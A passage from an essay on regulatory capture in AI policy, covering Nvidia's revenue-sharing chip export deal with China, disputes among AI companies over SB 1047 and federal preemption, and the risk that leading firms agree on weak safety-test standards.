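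Wei's experts disagreed about how much these moves mattered, but some expected more of them once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to want a job in it later. Governments need people who understand the technology, so banning such moves would also have drawbacks.

The strongest case for capture in the record may be Nvidia's deal to sell chips to China, which involved no essay. In August 2025, after Jensen Huang had bargained with the president in person, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. If the public interest is the purpose of the statute, as Carpenter suggests, then officials should license chip exports according to national security. A share of revenue does nothing for national security, and the export-control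 law forbids officials to charge a fee for considering a licence. Nvidia clearly wanted the change and worked for it, but it is less certain that Nvidia's efforts caused it, since the administration also had to consider its trade talks with China.

### Rivals and what they agree on

Stigler wrote as if all the companies in an industry wanted the same thing, but AI companies have fought each other over almost every major rule. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version. Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied against each other on chips. In 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to override state safety laws, while Anthropic would accept this only if Congress also passed a strong federal law.

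These disputes make it harder for any one company to capture regulators, because each company has a reason to expose what its rivals are asking for. Without the disputes, Miller's article and Sacks's posts would have had fewer readers. Officials also hear competing technical claims, so they depend less on a single company for information. That dependence was a serious problem for the regulators who dealt with AT&T.

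The protection fails where the companies agree, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted developers to write their own safety frameworks, and neither was asking for a law requiring a licence to train a model. In *The American Prospect*, critics of pacing feared that agreement among the largest companies would produce a cartel. A less obvious risk is that the leading companies all prefer the same weak definition of a safety test, so none of them has a reason to tell officials it is weak. Independent evaluators would be most useful where the companies agree, and the audits that California dropped would have funded some of them.
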